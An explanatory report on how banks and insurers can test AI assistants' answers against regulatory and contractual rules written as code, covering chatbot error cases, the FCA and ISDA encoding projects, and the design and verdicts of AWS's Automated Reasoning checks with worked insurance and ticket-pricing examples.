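# Machine-readable regulatory rules as a check on AI outputs in finance and insurance

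## What is being checked, and why do firms want a check?

A machine-readable regulatory rule is a legal or contractual requirement in a form that software can process. Banks and insurers can use such rules to test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is about to tell a customer, or do on the customer's behalf. If the answer conflicts with a rule, the software holds it back.

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write a reply to whatever a person types. The best known product of this kind is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. A language model composes each reply afresh instead of picking one from a list of approved answers, so it can deal with questions nobody foresaw, but it can also state a nonexistent fee or deadline as fluently as a real one. When a firm connects a model to other software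 so that it can look up an account, fill in a form or send money in pursuit of a goal, the result is called an agent.

### What the systems tell customers and do for them

An insurer's AI assistant may tell a policyholder whether the policy covers a burst pipe. A lender's assistant may explain why the lender refused a loan. Other systems quote fees, recommend products or start payments. In each case a rule determines the right answer, so an output can be wrong even if its grammar and general knowledge are sound.

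Several British insurers launched or expanded services in ChatGPT during 2026. Aviva, the first major UK insurer with an app there, extended it to life insurance two months after launch (Hughes, 2026, *Aviva expands ChatGPT insurance app*). In September the pet insurer ManyPets launched a "guidance" service, which customers can use to learn about lifetime policies that pay between £3,000 and £20,000 in vet fees (O'Hanlon, 2026, *ManyPets launches 'guidance' service on ChatGPT*). By the end of October Ageas was offering direct car insurance quotes through its Esure brand, which Ageas says was a first for a UK motor insurer (Simms, 2026, *Ageas claims UK motor insurer first on ChatGPT*).

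The use of AI assistants in lending looks more uneven. A researcher told PaymentsJournal that banks' chatbots had almost never answered basic questions from the researcher's team about loan eligibility. The online mortgage lender Better, by contrast, runs a voice assistant, Betsy, that takes applicants through the process.

Agents make AI errors more serious, because a wrong payment is harder to reverse than a wrong sentence. At the end of 2025, NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials of agents with retail customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). They were working with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, considered the speed at which agents act to be the main new risk. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study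 of how AI is changing the sector, also describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

The best UK figures on AI adoption come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and FCA published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The figure was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, although the regulators caution that the three surveys differed in respondents and scope.

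The 86% describes the firms that responded, not all financial firms. The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, 2026), and firms that used AI may well have been more willing to answer. A separate official survey from early 2025, cited in the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI. Firm size probably explains much of the gap, since across the whole economy larger firms had adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

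For present purposes the questions about agents matter more, and 105 firms answered those.

| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Any agent in use | 80% |
| Agents that support a human decision | 80% |
| Agents that carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Agents that need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Agents for automated customer communications | 16% now, 34% including plans for the next year |
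| Agents for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes | 9% at most, including plans for the next year |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms, so agents that move a customer's money on their own initiative are still rare in this sample. The typical agent prepares something for an employee. But the firms' plans would double their use of automated messages to customers within a year. The 46% figure describes how much freedom the agents have. It is not the share of firms that test outputs against rules in code, because a firm can enforce "predefined rules" in many ways.

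Findings abroad are similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* describes a global survey in which four in five firms used AI, mostly for back-office work such as software engineering rather than customer support.

### What a wrong answer looks like

The best documented case of a chatbot giving a customer wrong terms involves Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Information Age's *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes* reports that Air Canada's rule required passengers to apply before booking, and the airline refused the refund on that ground. It also argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia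 rejected that argument in February 2024, and the tribunal member called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, 2026). Moffatt received C$650.88 plus interest and fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*.

The sum was small, but an assistant that gives one customer a wrong condition may well give it to many others. A firm also cannot count on a disclaimer to protect it. A Munich court has since told Google that disclaimers on its generative AI do not work, as Lucas reported in *What the Munich Google ruling means for insurers* (2026).

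Insurance has produced milder examples. One, *DRN-5285317*, reached the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. A man renewing his home insurance told Aviva's chatbot that he wanted to opt out of automatic renewal. The chatbot sent him to a "Details" tab in his online account, but he could not find it. A human agent explained that the tab might not show while a policy was up for renewal, and that the chatbot sometimes got things wrong. She also confirmed that the policy would not renew automatically, so he lost nothing. His complaint was mainly about her conduct, and the ombudsman rejected it in 2025.

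People make the same sort of mistake. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5692721*, a human adviser at the insurance firm BISL misled a customer in a web chat about his cover for driving other people's cars. That cover no longer applied because his own car was a write-off. BISL apologised and offered him £50, later £80.

The bereavement discount existed, the tab existed, and the policy did include cover for other cars, but each answer left out the condition that made it wrong for that customer on that day. Such an answer sounds right to the customer, and often to an employee who skims it, because nothing in the wording looks odd. Three cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they do show that a check has to be good at catching missing conditions.

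### Ways to guard an output

Suppose a customer with £150,000 left on a fixed-rate mortgage asks the bank's assistant what it would cost to repay the whole loan on 1 March. Under the contract, anyone who repays before the fixed rate ends on 31 March owes a charge of 2% of the balance, so the right answer is £3,000. The assistant drafts a reply saying there is no charge.

In human review, an employee reads the draft before it goes out. An employee who opens the contract will catch this mistake, but checking the answer properly means repeating the work, which removes much of the reason for automating it. A reviewer in a hurry can also overlook a condition, as BISL's adviser did.

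Before the model answers, retrieval software searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives. The assistant's prompt would then include the clause about 31 March. This helps the model answer but does not test the answer, and a model can misapply a clause that it has been given.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, measured how often that happens with loan covenants, the financial conditions that a company must meet under its loan agreement. A typical covenant limits total debt to three times yearly earnings. Hall and Eiers gave language models a covenant's text and the borrower's figures, and asked whether the borrower complied and how much room it had left. When the borrower was 20% inside the limit, a small model answered 76.5% of the questions correctly. When the borrower was 1 to 5% over the limit, its accuracy fell to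 44.7%. The accuracy of a model ten times as large fell from 94.6% to 52.2%. Both models date from 2024 and the best current ones are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to how accurate a bank's assistant is today. The drop is more interesting, because these models did worst just past the limit, where a mistake means that the lender misses a breach or misjudges its size.

An LLM (large language model) judge is a second language model that assesses the first one's output. The bank could give it the draft reply and the contract and ask whether the two agree. A judge can assess whether an explanation is clear or a tone is suitable, which no formula can do. But to check the mortgage charge, it has to read the same clause and do the same calculation as the assistant, and it can make the same mistake.

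There is some evidence for this in the same work. Hall and Eiers trained a model to translate covenants into formulas. In one version, an LLM judge graded the model's attempts. In the other, software tested each formula just below, at and just above the stated limit. The model trained with the judge reached 91.4% accuracy, and the one trained with the software reached 94.8%. The judge tended to miss small errors, such as a wrong threshold. I would not rely heavily on this experiment because it involved grading formulas in training, not replies to customers, but it is consistent with the results on covenants.

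A keyword filter scans text for forbidden words or patterns. It is cheap and fast, and would stop a reply that promised "guaranteed returns". It would not catch the mortgage reply, because "no charge" is the right thing to tell a customer who repays in April. Filters also block acceptable text. Fortune (2025) reported that an older Virgin Money chatbot had scolded a customer after treating the bank's own name as an insult, although the bank said that more than a single word had triggered the response.

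The remaining option is to write the rule itself as code. An encoded rule is a legal, regulatory or contractual requirement in a formal language that a program can evaluate. For the mortgage it might amount to this:

- if the repayment date is on or before 31 March, the charge equals 0.02 × the balance;
- otherwise the charge equals 0.

A rule set is all the encoded rules a firm uses for a given task, together with the variables they refer to (here the date, the balance and the charge). The checker is the software that tests an output against the rule set before the firm releases it. It first has to turn the drafted sentence into a value, here a charge of zero. It can then pass the rule set and the values to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. The rule above, a date of 1 March, a balance of £150,000 and a charge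 of zero cannot all be true, so the bank holds the reply back.

The check appeals to a bank because the calculation is exact, the same inputs always give the same result, and the bank can point to the rule that the draft broke. Someone also has to translate the clause only once, and the program can then apply it to every customer with the same terms. The checker can still pass an output that is wrong (a false approval) or stop one that is right (a false block). If whoever encoded the mortgage clause typed 0.002 instead of 0.02, the checker would consistently make both errors.

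Firms can use these guards together. For example, a bank might use retrieval to help the assistant answer, a checker to test the figures, and an employee to review whatever the checker stops.

### Where the rules come from

Hall and Eiers note that financial institutions routinely check figures against contractual, regulatory and internal rules. The distinction matters when encoding the rules, because the three kinds differ in how precise they are and in who has the authority to interpret them.

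Public regulation comes from legislatures and regulators. Some rules are exact enough to write as a formula, such as the FCA's cap on payday loan interest and fees at 0.8% of the amount borrowed per day. Others are deliberately broad, such as the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Any firm may encode a regulation for its own use, but its interpretation doesn't bind anyone else, and a regulator or court may later disagree with it.

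Even a clearly worded regulation can be hard to encode if one mistakes its type. *Simplifying Compliance*, by MacNeil, Cummins and colleagues, distinguishes between mandatory rules, default rules that the parties to a contract may change, "comply or explain" rules that a firm may depart from if it gives its reasons, and voluntary codes and guidance. A checker that treated all of these as mandatory would block much lawful conduct. The paper also points out that financial firms have duties under general law, such as data protection and an agent's duty of loyalty to a client. A rule set built only from the financial regulator's handbook would omit those duties.

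A firm's own procedures are the easiest to encode. Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5741522* records that at HSBC only the complaints team could authorise compensation, and only if it found the bank at fault. A checker could apply that rule to an AI assistant by blocking any offer of compensation that the complaints team had not approved. If a procedure's wording is vague, the firm can rewrite it, which it cannot do with a statute.

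The customer's contract falls between the two. The firm usually drafted it and can encode it, but the wording binds both sides, and in a dispute an ombudsman or a court decides what it means. Contracts also differ from customer to customer, and checking an output against one requires facts about the customer as well as the text. The clause on driving other cars in the BISL case is simple enough to encode, but to apply it, the checker would also have to know that this customer's own car was a write-off.

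A single reply can fall under all three. The mortgage contract sets the 2% charge, an internal procedure may set out who can waive it, and regulation limits what charges a lender may impose. A checker that contained only the contract terms would approve "£3,000" even if the charge were unlawful. If the customer then asked whether repaying early was a good idea, the answer would depend on their savings, plans and appetite for risk, and on what counts as a good outcome for them. A formal check can settle the question about the charge, but probably not the request for advice.

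## Which financial and insurance rules already exist as data or code?

The bank in the mortgage example had to encode its own contract because no other firm uses exactly those terms. But thousands of firms follow the same public regulations, so a regulator or trade body could encode them once for everyone. This has happened for some rules on reporting derivatives trades. For the rules on what firms tell customers, regulators now offer well-organised text, but a firm that wants code generally has to write its own.

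### From a page to a program

A rule can take four forms, from a document that people read to a program that gives an answer. One such rule is the right to cancel an insurance policy. The FCA's *ICOBS 7 Cancellation*, a chapter of its conduct rules for insurers, gives consumers 30 days to cancel a contract that includes pure protection (such as life insurance that pays only on death) or payment protection (which meets loan repayments), and 14 days to cancel most other insurance. They don't have to give a reason or pay a penalty.

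When this rule is a sentence in a PDF, software can search for the word "cancel" but can't reliably determine where the rule ends or whether it is still in force.

Tagged text lets a program fetch exactly the provision it needs and detect a change in the wording. The web version, the FCA's *ICOBS 7.1 The right to cancel*, identifies the cancellation provision as ICOBS 7.1.1 R, where R stands for rule. The next paragraph is 7.1.2 G, where G stands for guidance. This text is machine-readable, meaning that software can find its parts, but the program still can't work out whether a particular customer is in time to cancel.

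A structured obligation (here a right) breaks the sentence into its elements:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Who holds the right | The consumer |
| What it allows | Cancelling without penalty or reason |
| Time limit | 30 days with pure protection or payment protection, otherwise 14 |
| Start | The day the contract is concluded or the day the consumer receives the terms and other required information, whichever is later (for pure protection, the first date is when the customer learns that the contract is concluded) |
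| Exceptions | Six, including travel and similar policies of less than a month, and pure protection of six months or less unless sold at a distance |

LegalRuleML, an open standard from the industry body OASIS, is a format for machine-readable legal rules. Its tags mark obligations, permissions and prohibitions, the dates when they apply, and which rule prevails if two conflict. Separate software has to draw conclusions from the rules.

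A machine-executable rule can be run on a customer's facts. In simplified form:

- if any of the six exceptions applies, the time limit is 0 days;
- otherwise, if the contract includes pure protection or payment protection, it is 30 days;
- otherwise, it is 14 days;
- the customer can cancel by sending notice within that limit, counted from the start date.

Writing even this short program requires decisions that the rule leaves open. Suppose a customer buys car insurance online on 1 March and receives the terms on 4 March. The last day to cancel is 17 March if 4 March counts as day one, or 18 March if counting begins the day after. The programmer has to choose between these dates before the program will run, although a lawyer might settle the question from general principles for counting days.

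The exceptions are also easy to get wrong. The FCA's guidance treats any policy as short-term if the insured event lasts less than a month, so someone who insures a one-day wedding six months ahead has no right to cancel under the rule. A programmer who encoded the rule but skipped the guidance could easily treat this as a six-month policy.

Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux and colleagues presented in 2021, is designed for laws that set a general rule and then make exceptions to it. The programmer writes the rule, attaches the exceptions, and can attach further exceptions to those. The code sits beside the passage of law it implements, so that a lawyer can compare them.

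In Catala, 14 days could be the general rule, with "30 days" and "no right to cancel" as exceptions. Both exceptions apply to a three-month life policy bought in person, so Catala reports a conflict unless the programmer has ranked one above the other. In the list above, the order of the lines decides which exception applies, without a warning, and a programmer who swapped the first two lines would give this customer 30 days by mistake. The early examples in Catala included French family benefits and a section of the US tax code, which mostly concern calculating an amount.

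### The British pilots

The FCA and the Bank of England have tried to turn financial rules into code. Firms regularly send regulators reports on their business, and the regulators wanted software to produce these reports directly from each firm's data. After hackathons in 2016 and 2017, they ran a six-month pilot of "Digital Regulatory Reporting" with six financial firms in 2018.

The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* describes how engineers and subject experts wrote the logic of two requirements in JavaScript, an ordinary programming language. Under the first, no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sold could exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. The second required a bank's core capital to be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. The regulator's system sent the code to the firms' systems, which ran it on invented data and returned the results.

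The prototype worked, but encoding the rules was harder than their wording suggests. Few financial rules are more precise than these two, yet the team concluded that even rules meant to be unambiguous need rewording before they can be converted to code efficiently. The text leaves out details that a person has to supply. The team also started to design a special-purpose language for regulation and generated some code from it, but ran out of time to test that code in the prototype. None of the methods had yet been shown to work at scale.

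A second pilot, in 2019, examined whether the idea would pay for itself. In the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment*, participants estimated that mortgage reporting cost a large firm £450,000 a year to run and another £700,000 to change, before technology costs. Inconsistent interpretation of the rules was one of the main causes of these costs. Even so, participants thought a system for mortgage reports alone was unlikely to be viable, though they expected firms to benefit sooner if it also handled two other areas of reporting. No existing product met all their requirements.

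These estimates came from limited surveys and predate modern language models. The 2018 team lacked the resources to try extracting rules from text automatically. Translation may well be much cheaper now, but someone still has to decide what the text leaves open.

The pilots do not appear to have produced an official executable rulebook. The Bank of England's engagement ended with the proof of concept, according to its *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2*. The FCA's *Digital regulatory reporting* describes a third phase that lays the foundations to "eventually" create executable rules. Later joint plans in the Bank of England's *Bank and FCA response to phase two industry recommendations and future strategy* deal with the data that regulators collect, and include a way to retire collections they no longer need.

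### Rulebooks and data standards

The FCA has made its rulebook, the Handbook, easier for software to use. It launched a new Handbook website in September 2025. The FCA's *FAQ* describes the Handbook as machine-readable, meaning that a computer can ingest, search and read every part of it.

HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR Update 6 August 2026* (2026) reported that the FCA had added an application programming interface (API) in early August 2026. Firms' software can use it to request Handbook text directly, free of charge. In *Making compliance simpler*, the FCA's Smith expects firms to use the API to link rules to their products, track amendments and give AI tools the current text.

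For a firm with a checker, the main benefit of the FCA's Handbook API may be help in keeping its rules up to date. If the FCA changed the cancellation period, software could alert whoever maintains the rule set. But the API supplies only current and future versions, according to the FCA's *Launch of Handbook API*, and returns an error for past dates. An answer about a policy sold three years ago may depend on the rule in force then, so the firm would need its own archive or an employee to look up the old version on the website.

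FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, announced in an October 2022 notice that it had tagged the 40 most viewed rules on its website by subject. They include the rules on suitable recommendations and on communications with the public, both of which matter to a broker that uses an AI assistant. Software can use the tags to find the communications rule, but not to determine whether a particular sentence complies with it.

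FINRA simplified the tags in November 2024 after industry feedback. It still describes its search tool as a prototype and warns firms that relying on it is no defence if they break a rule. Firms can also load the tagged rules into their own compliance systems.

The US Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 covers the data that firms report rather than the rules themselves. Nine federal agencies published joint standards under the Act on 25 June (Federal Register, 2026). The standards include a common identifier for companies and common formats for dates and currencies. They took effect on 1 October, but no report changes until an agency takes further action. The Act gives most of the agencies two years to bring their own standards into effect.

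FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* reports that data experts expect the standards to reduce errors and make AI outputs more reliable, but not soon. The standards don't encode any rules, but they could make rules easier to encode, because one program can serve many firms only if they record the same facts in the same way.

### Code for derivatives reports

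The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) has gone furthest in encoding regulation for a whole industry. Many countries require firms to report their trades in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The requirements are similar but not identical. ISDA (2023) points out that a firm can't simply reuse the work it did for one country in another. Two firms may also read the same requirement differently.

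In ISDA's system, also called Digital Regulatory Reporting, a committee of firms first agrees on one reading of each set of rules. ISDA then turns that reading into code using the Common Domain Model, a free standard for describing financial products, trades and what happens to a trade over its life. A firm converts its records to this standard and runs the code to produce its report.

The first release, which ISDA (2022) announced in November 2022, covered amended rules from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. By April 2026 the system covered eight sets of rules, according to Mondo Visione's *Natixis CIB Adopts ISDA’s Digital Regulatory Reporting Solution* (2026), and ISDA had committed to 14 reporting regimes in nine jurisdictions. Natixis CIB, a French corporate and investment bank, had put the code into production. LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's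 parent company, had built it into a trade-processing platform.

This is real use, well beyond the British prototypes, but adoption has been slow. Jheeta (2026) writes in *The CDM is useful, so why aren't more people using it?* that the Common Domain Model has struggled to attract users since it began, although new uses and AI have made its contributors more hopeful. Fitting the model to existing systems is likely one obstacle. ISDA (2025) found in interviews that some firms build it into the systems where trade data originates, while others convert the data only when a report is due.

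ISDA is now applying AI to the code. Mondo Visione's *ISDA Animation* (2026) describes plans for agents that would turn rule changes into code and explain past coding choices. In October, ISDA launched a tool that links coding decisions to the regulatory requirements and industry discussions behind them (Srinivasan, 2026, *ISDA launches AI-driven DRR traceability tool*). A bank's checker would need a similar record so that an employee who disagrees with a block can see how the rule's coders interpreted it and why.

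### Why the rules about customers are still text

These projects contain little code for the rules on dealing with customers, which is consistent with the idea that executable rules are concentrated in reporting and calculation.

| Project | Form | Rules on what firms tell customers? |
|---|---|---|
| British reporting pilots | Prototype code | No |
| ISDA's reporting system | Executable code in use | No |
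| FCA Handbook API | Structured text | Yes, as text |
| FINRA's search tool | Text tagged by subject | Yes, as text |
| US joint data standards | Standards for reported data | No |

The pattern arises partly because regulators and ISDA set out to improve reporting, so they encoded reporting rules. They had good reason to start there, since the FCA alone receives 500,000 scheduled reports a year and cites consultancies' estimates that reporting costs UK firms £1.5 billion to £4 billion annually. Banks and insurers may also have encoded conduct rules privately, which a comparison of public projects would miss.

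Conduct rules can also be encoded. For example, the main terms of the right to cancel fit in a few lines. An insurer could use them to check an AI assistant's statement that a customer has 14 days left to cancel.

Many other conduct rules describe an outcome, though, and the FCA is considering using that approach more in insurance. *CP26/22*, a 2026 FCA consultation, presents its changes as a way to reduce complexity and give firms more flexibility. One proposal concerns detailed disclosure requirements, such as making sure customers who buy without advice understand that they must judge for themselves whether a policy meets their needs. In a passage quoted by Health & Protection, the FCA calls these requirements "no longer necessary", partly because the Consumer Duty already obliges firms to help customers make properly informed decisions.

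A program can easily test whether a reply contains a required statement, but testing whether the customer can now make an informed decision is much harder. Replacing the first requirement with the second may be good for customers, who don't always read standard warnings, but it would leave less for a program to check.

### One official reading for everyone

Supporters of encoded regulation think regulators should publish the code themselves. The OECD's *Cracking the Code* (2020) proposed that governments produce an official machine-readable version of their rules alongside the version for people, and ideally draft the two together. An official drafting the cancellation rule this way would have to decide whether the first day counts, and could then write the answer into the text.

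The 2018 pilot team found human translation expensive, but thought it could be much more efficient if done once for all firms instead of separately at hundreds of them. ISDA makes the same argument for its shared reading of the reporting rules.

If ISDA's committee misread a rule, every firm that relied on the shared code would misreport in the same way. That is probably still better than each firm making its own mistakes, since one correction to the code would fix the error for every firm. Firms can also compare the code with their own reading instead of adopting it, a use that ISDA's chief executive, Scott O'Malia, suggested at the launch.

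Machine-readable rules may be slow to reach customer service. Conditions were unusually favourable for ISDA, with detailed rules, a strong trade body and large firms that all owed similar reports, yet adoption was still difficult. The rules about customers are vaguer, and nobody in these projects has begun to encode them for the industry. AI may speed up the work of turning rules into code, but for now a bank that wants to check its assistant's answers will probably have to build most of the rule set itself.

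### Insurance policies as code

An insurer can turn its own policies into computable contracts without waiting for a regulator. Software can then apply the contract terms to the facts of a case.

CodeX, Stanford University's centre for legal informatics, has used a tool called the Insurance Analyst to explore representing the terms of an insurance policy as logical rules. Given a description of what happened, a program can then work out whether the policy pays and which condition or exclusion determines the result.

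InsurLE is a controlled language for insurance, a restricted form of English with fixed sentence patterns that software can translate into logic. In such a language, the clause from the BISL case might read: "The policyholder is insured to drive another person's car if the policyholder's own car is not a write-off." An underwriter can read that sentence without training in programming, and a program can apply it.

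These tools are closer to what an insurer's assistant tells customers than any of the regulatory projects are. They are most useful for new policies, because the insurer can still choose wording that is easy to translate into code. For a policy already in force, the insurer has to encode the words the customer agreed to, including phrases such as "reasonable care" that remain inexact in any coding language.

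## How does software test an AI's answer against encoded rules?

An insurer that has its policy in code still has to turn its AI assistant's answers into values that the code can test. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells the best documented system for doing this, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc). *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, which first appeared in November 2025, describes its design.

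ARc combines language models, which can interpret ordinary English, with a solver, which can't interpret English but is exact in logic and arithmetic. Before the assistant goes live, ARc turns the firm's document into a rule set. Each time the assistant drafts an answer, ARc translates it into logic and tests it against those rules.

### Turning a document into a rule set

ARc first splits the document into passages, because language models reason less reliably over long texts. A model then picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers that puts the operator first, so "if x, then y" becomes `(=> x y)`. When a rule contains an error that software can detect, such as a missing bracket, ARc returns it to the model for repair.

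ARc then merges the passages. A policy might set an age limit on page 2 and a daily benefit on page 9. If the model named the customer's age `age` in one passage and `insuredAge` in the other, the age limit might never affect the benefit. ARc therefore converts each variable into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats variables with very similar meanings as one. It also renames variables that share a name but differ in meaning, and drops duplicate rules.

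Each variable also has a description in plain English. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these descriptions are the most important factor in translating answers correctly. If a variable counts months of employment, "how long the employee has worked" is a poor description because it omits the unit, so a model may not convert "two years" to 24.

Rule sets can become large. ARc produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a document of 274 short pages. AWS advises firms to limit each rule set to one subject, such as loan eligibility, which also makes the rules easier for people to vet.

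Vetting starts with a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code. It flags variables that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules unconnected to the rest. Experts can then inspect the rules as SMT-LIB code or as "if … then …" sentences in English. ARc builds the English from templates rather than with a language model, which could introduce mistakes. A reviewer can type a correction in ordinary language, and a model edits the rules to match. ARc also links each rule to the statements in the document that support it, so an underwriter who doesn't read code can compare them.

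The experts can also test the rules with sample questions and answers, each labeled with the verdict they expect. If the actual verdict differs, either the rules or the translation of the sample may be wrong. To separate these causes, ARc can have the solver generate test cases directly from the rules, without translating any text. If an expert disagrees with one of these cases, the rules must be wrong.

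An and colleagues vetted a rule set for the airline Ryanair's refund terms. The terms open with a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, and list exceptions in a later section. The language model encoded the opening statement without its exceptions. A question about a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding then matched one rule that refused a refund and another that granted it. ARc flagged the conflict and identified both rules, but a person had to decide how to revise them. Vetting the whole document took several hours.

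Insurance policies often have a similar structure, with a promise to pay near the front and exclusions further back, so an insurer should probably expect the same mistake in its own rule sets and look for it.

### Turning an answer into premises and a conclusion

When the assistant drafts an answer, ARc uses language models to translate the customer's question and the draft together into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim to test). Most premises come from the question, but an answer can add its own, as in "since you're under 80". An answer that makes several claims produces several pairs of premises and conclusions.

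A model can misread the text when translating it, so ARc's strictest setting requires three translations to agree. A solver compares their meaning, not their wording. For example, one model might write that the customer's age is 78, and another that it is more than 77 and less than 79. The solver can prove that these are equivalent for whole numbers.

Each pair's confidence score is the share of the translations that imply "if these premises hold, so does this conclusion". A translation that makes the premises impossible doesn't count towards the score.

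Suppose a customer writes, "I had a fall, and caught pneumonia in hospital." Two of the three models might record the cause of the stay as sickness and the third as an accident. The sickness reading scores 2/3 and the accident reading 1/3. ARc's default threshold is 3/3, so it reports that the text is ambiguous and shows how the readings differ. A firm can lower the threshold so that ARc tests the majority reading, but this raises the risk of testing the wrong statement.

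Even full agreement doesn't prove that the translation is right, because three models can misread an unusual phrase in the same way. The solver will then give an exact result for a claim that isn't in the AI's answer.

### The verdicts

The rest of the check is pure logic. Let M be the rule set, P the premises and C the conclusion. To test whether C follows from M and P, the software gives the solver M, P and the negation of C. If these can't all be true together, C must be true whenever M and P are, which means that M and P entail C.

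| Verdict | Condition | What it means for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P entail C | It must be right |
| Invalid | M and P entail the opposite of C | It must be wrong |
| Satisfiable | M and P entail neither | It is right in some cases that fit the stated facts and wrong in others |
| Impossible | M entails that P is false | The stated facts contradict the rules |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold | The models disagree about its meaning |
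| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the rule set's variables | The solver has nothing to test |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | The solver doesn't test it |

ARc has to rule out Impossible before it checks for Valid. If the premises contradict the rules, no case fits both, so no such case can make the answer wrong. Any answer would then count as Valid by the test above.

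"Satisfiable" is an unfortunate name, because it sounds like a pass. An and colleagues treat only Valid as approval.

### A hospital claim worked through

Take an invented policy that pays $200 for each night in hospital. It covers accidents from the start and sickness from the policy's 31st day. It pays nothing to anyone aged 80 or over, and nothing for an injury from professional sport. An insurer could encode it in seven rules:

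1. If the customer is 80 or older, the stay is not covered.
2. If the cause is an accident in professional sport, the stay is not covered.
3. If the cause is sickness and the policy day is below 31, the stay is not covered.
4. If the customer is under 80 and the cause is an accident outside professional sport, the stay is covered.
5. If the customer is under 80, the cause is sickness and the policy day is 31 or later, the stay is covered.
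6. If the stay is covered, the benefit is $200 × the number of nights.
7. If the stay is not covered, the benefit is $0.

In SMT-LIB, rule 3 would look like this: `(=> (and (= cause SICKNESS) (< policyDay 31)) (not isCovered))`.

A 78-year-old customer goes into hospital with pneumonia on day 20 of the policy and stays four nights. The insurer's AI agent tells her she will receive $800. The table shows how the check treats this answer in her case and in two variations of it.

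| | Pneumonia | Fall at home | "An accident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Cause | Sickness | Accident | Accident |
| Policy day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Professional sport | Not stated | No | Not stated |
| Nights | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent's answer | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit under the rules | $0 | $800 | $800 or $0 |
| Verdict | Invalid | Valid | Satisfiable |

Under rule 3, the pneumonia stay is not covered, and rule 7 sets the benefit at $0. The rules, the facts and a benefit of $800 can't all be true, so the verdict is Invalid. The agent multiplied correctly but missed the waiting period. The customer hasn't mentioned sport, but that doesn't affect the verdict because the sport exclusion applies only to accidents.

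If she went into hospital after a fall at home, the waiting period no longer matters. The translation records an accident outside professional sport, rule 4 covers the stay, and rule 6 gives 4 × $200 = $800. No other benefit is consistent with the rules and these facts, so the answer is Valid.

Suppose that she did fall at home but wrote only that she had "an accident". The agent's answer is still right, but the solver finds two cases that fit what she wrote. She receives nothing if the accident happened in professional sport and $800 otherwise. The verdict therefore drops to Satisfiable, which makes this a false block.

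The solver treats every combination that the rules allow as possible, even a 78-year-old professional athlete, which an employee would recognize as unlikely. The insurer could change the variable's description so that the models default to "no" unless the customer mentions professional sport. That would approve more correct answers, but it would also approve $800 for an injured footballer who didn't mention his job.

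A better solution may be to change the answer. ARc returns both cases along with the verdict, and the agent can use them to write, "You'll receive $800, provided that the injury didn't happen in professional sport." That condition becomes a premise, so the new answer is Valid. Air Canada's chatbot and BISL's adviser both left out a condition that mattered. A Satisfiable verdict can expose such an omission if the rule set contains the condition.

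Small changes to this example would produce the remaining verdicts. If a customer wrote, "I'm 82 and my stay is covered, so what will I get for four nights?", the premises would contradict rule 1 and the verdict would be Impossible. If the agent promised payment by Friday, ARc could not test that promise because it would have no variable for the payment date.

### The park ticket that two models got wrong

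The calculation in the hospital example is easy to do by hand. In a harder example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 to spend wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

The regular ticket costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that, or $37.50. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission fee with credits, which they buy in groups of five. Each credit costs 60 cents and is worth $1 at the gate. Anyone who uses credits has their discount capped at 25%. A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

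Without credits, the discounted ticket costs $22.50. The processing fee raises that to $32.50, and tax raises it to $35.75, which is 35 cents too much. With credits, the smaller discount raises the fee to $38.125, but the visitor can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. The total is $32.125 before tax and $35.34 after, which leaves six cents.

The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to judge the chatbot's answer. Both accepted it. They considered credits but dismissed them because their discount was smaller, and never worked out the saving from paying 60 cents for a dollar's worth of admission. The solver found the case with 15 credits, the only number that works, and ARc returned Satisfiable.

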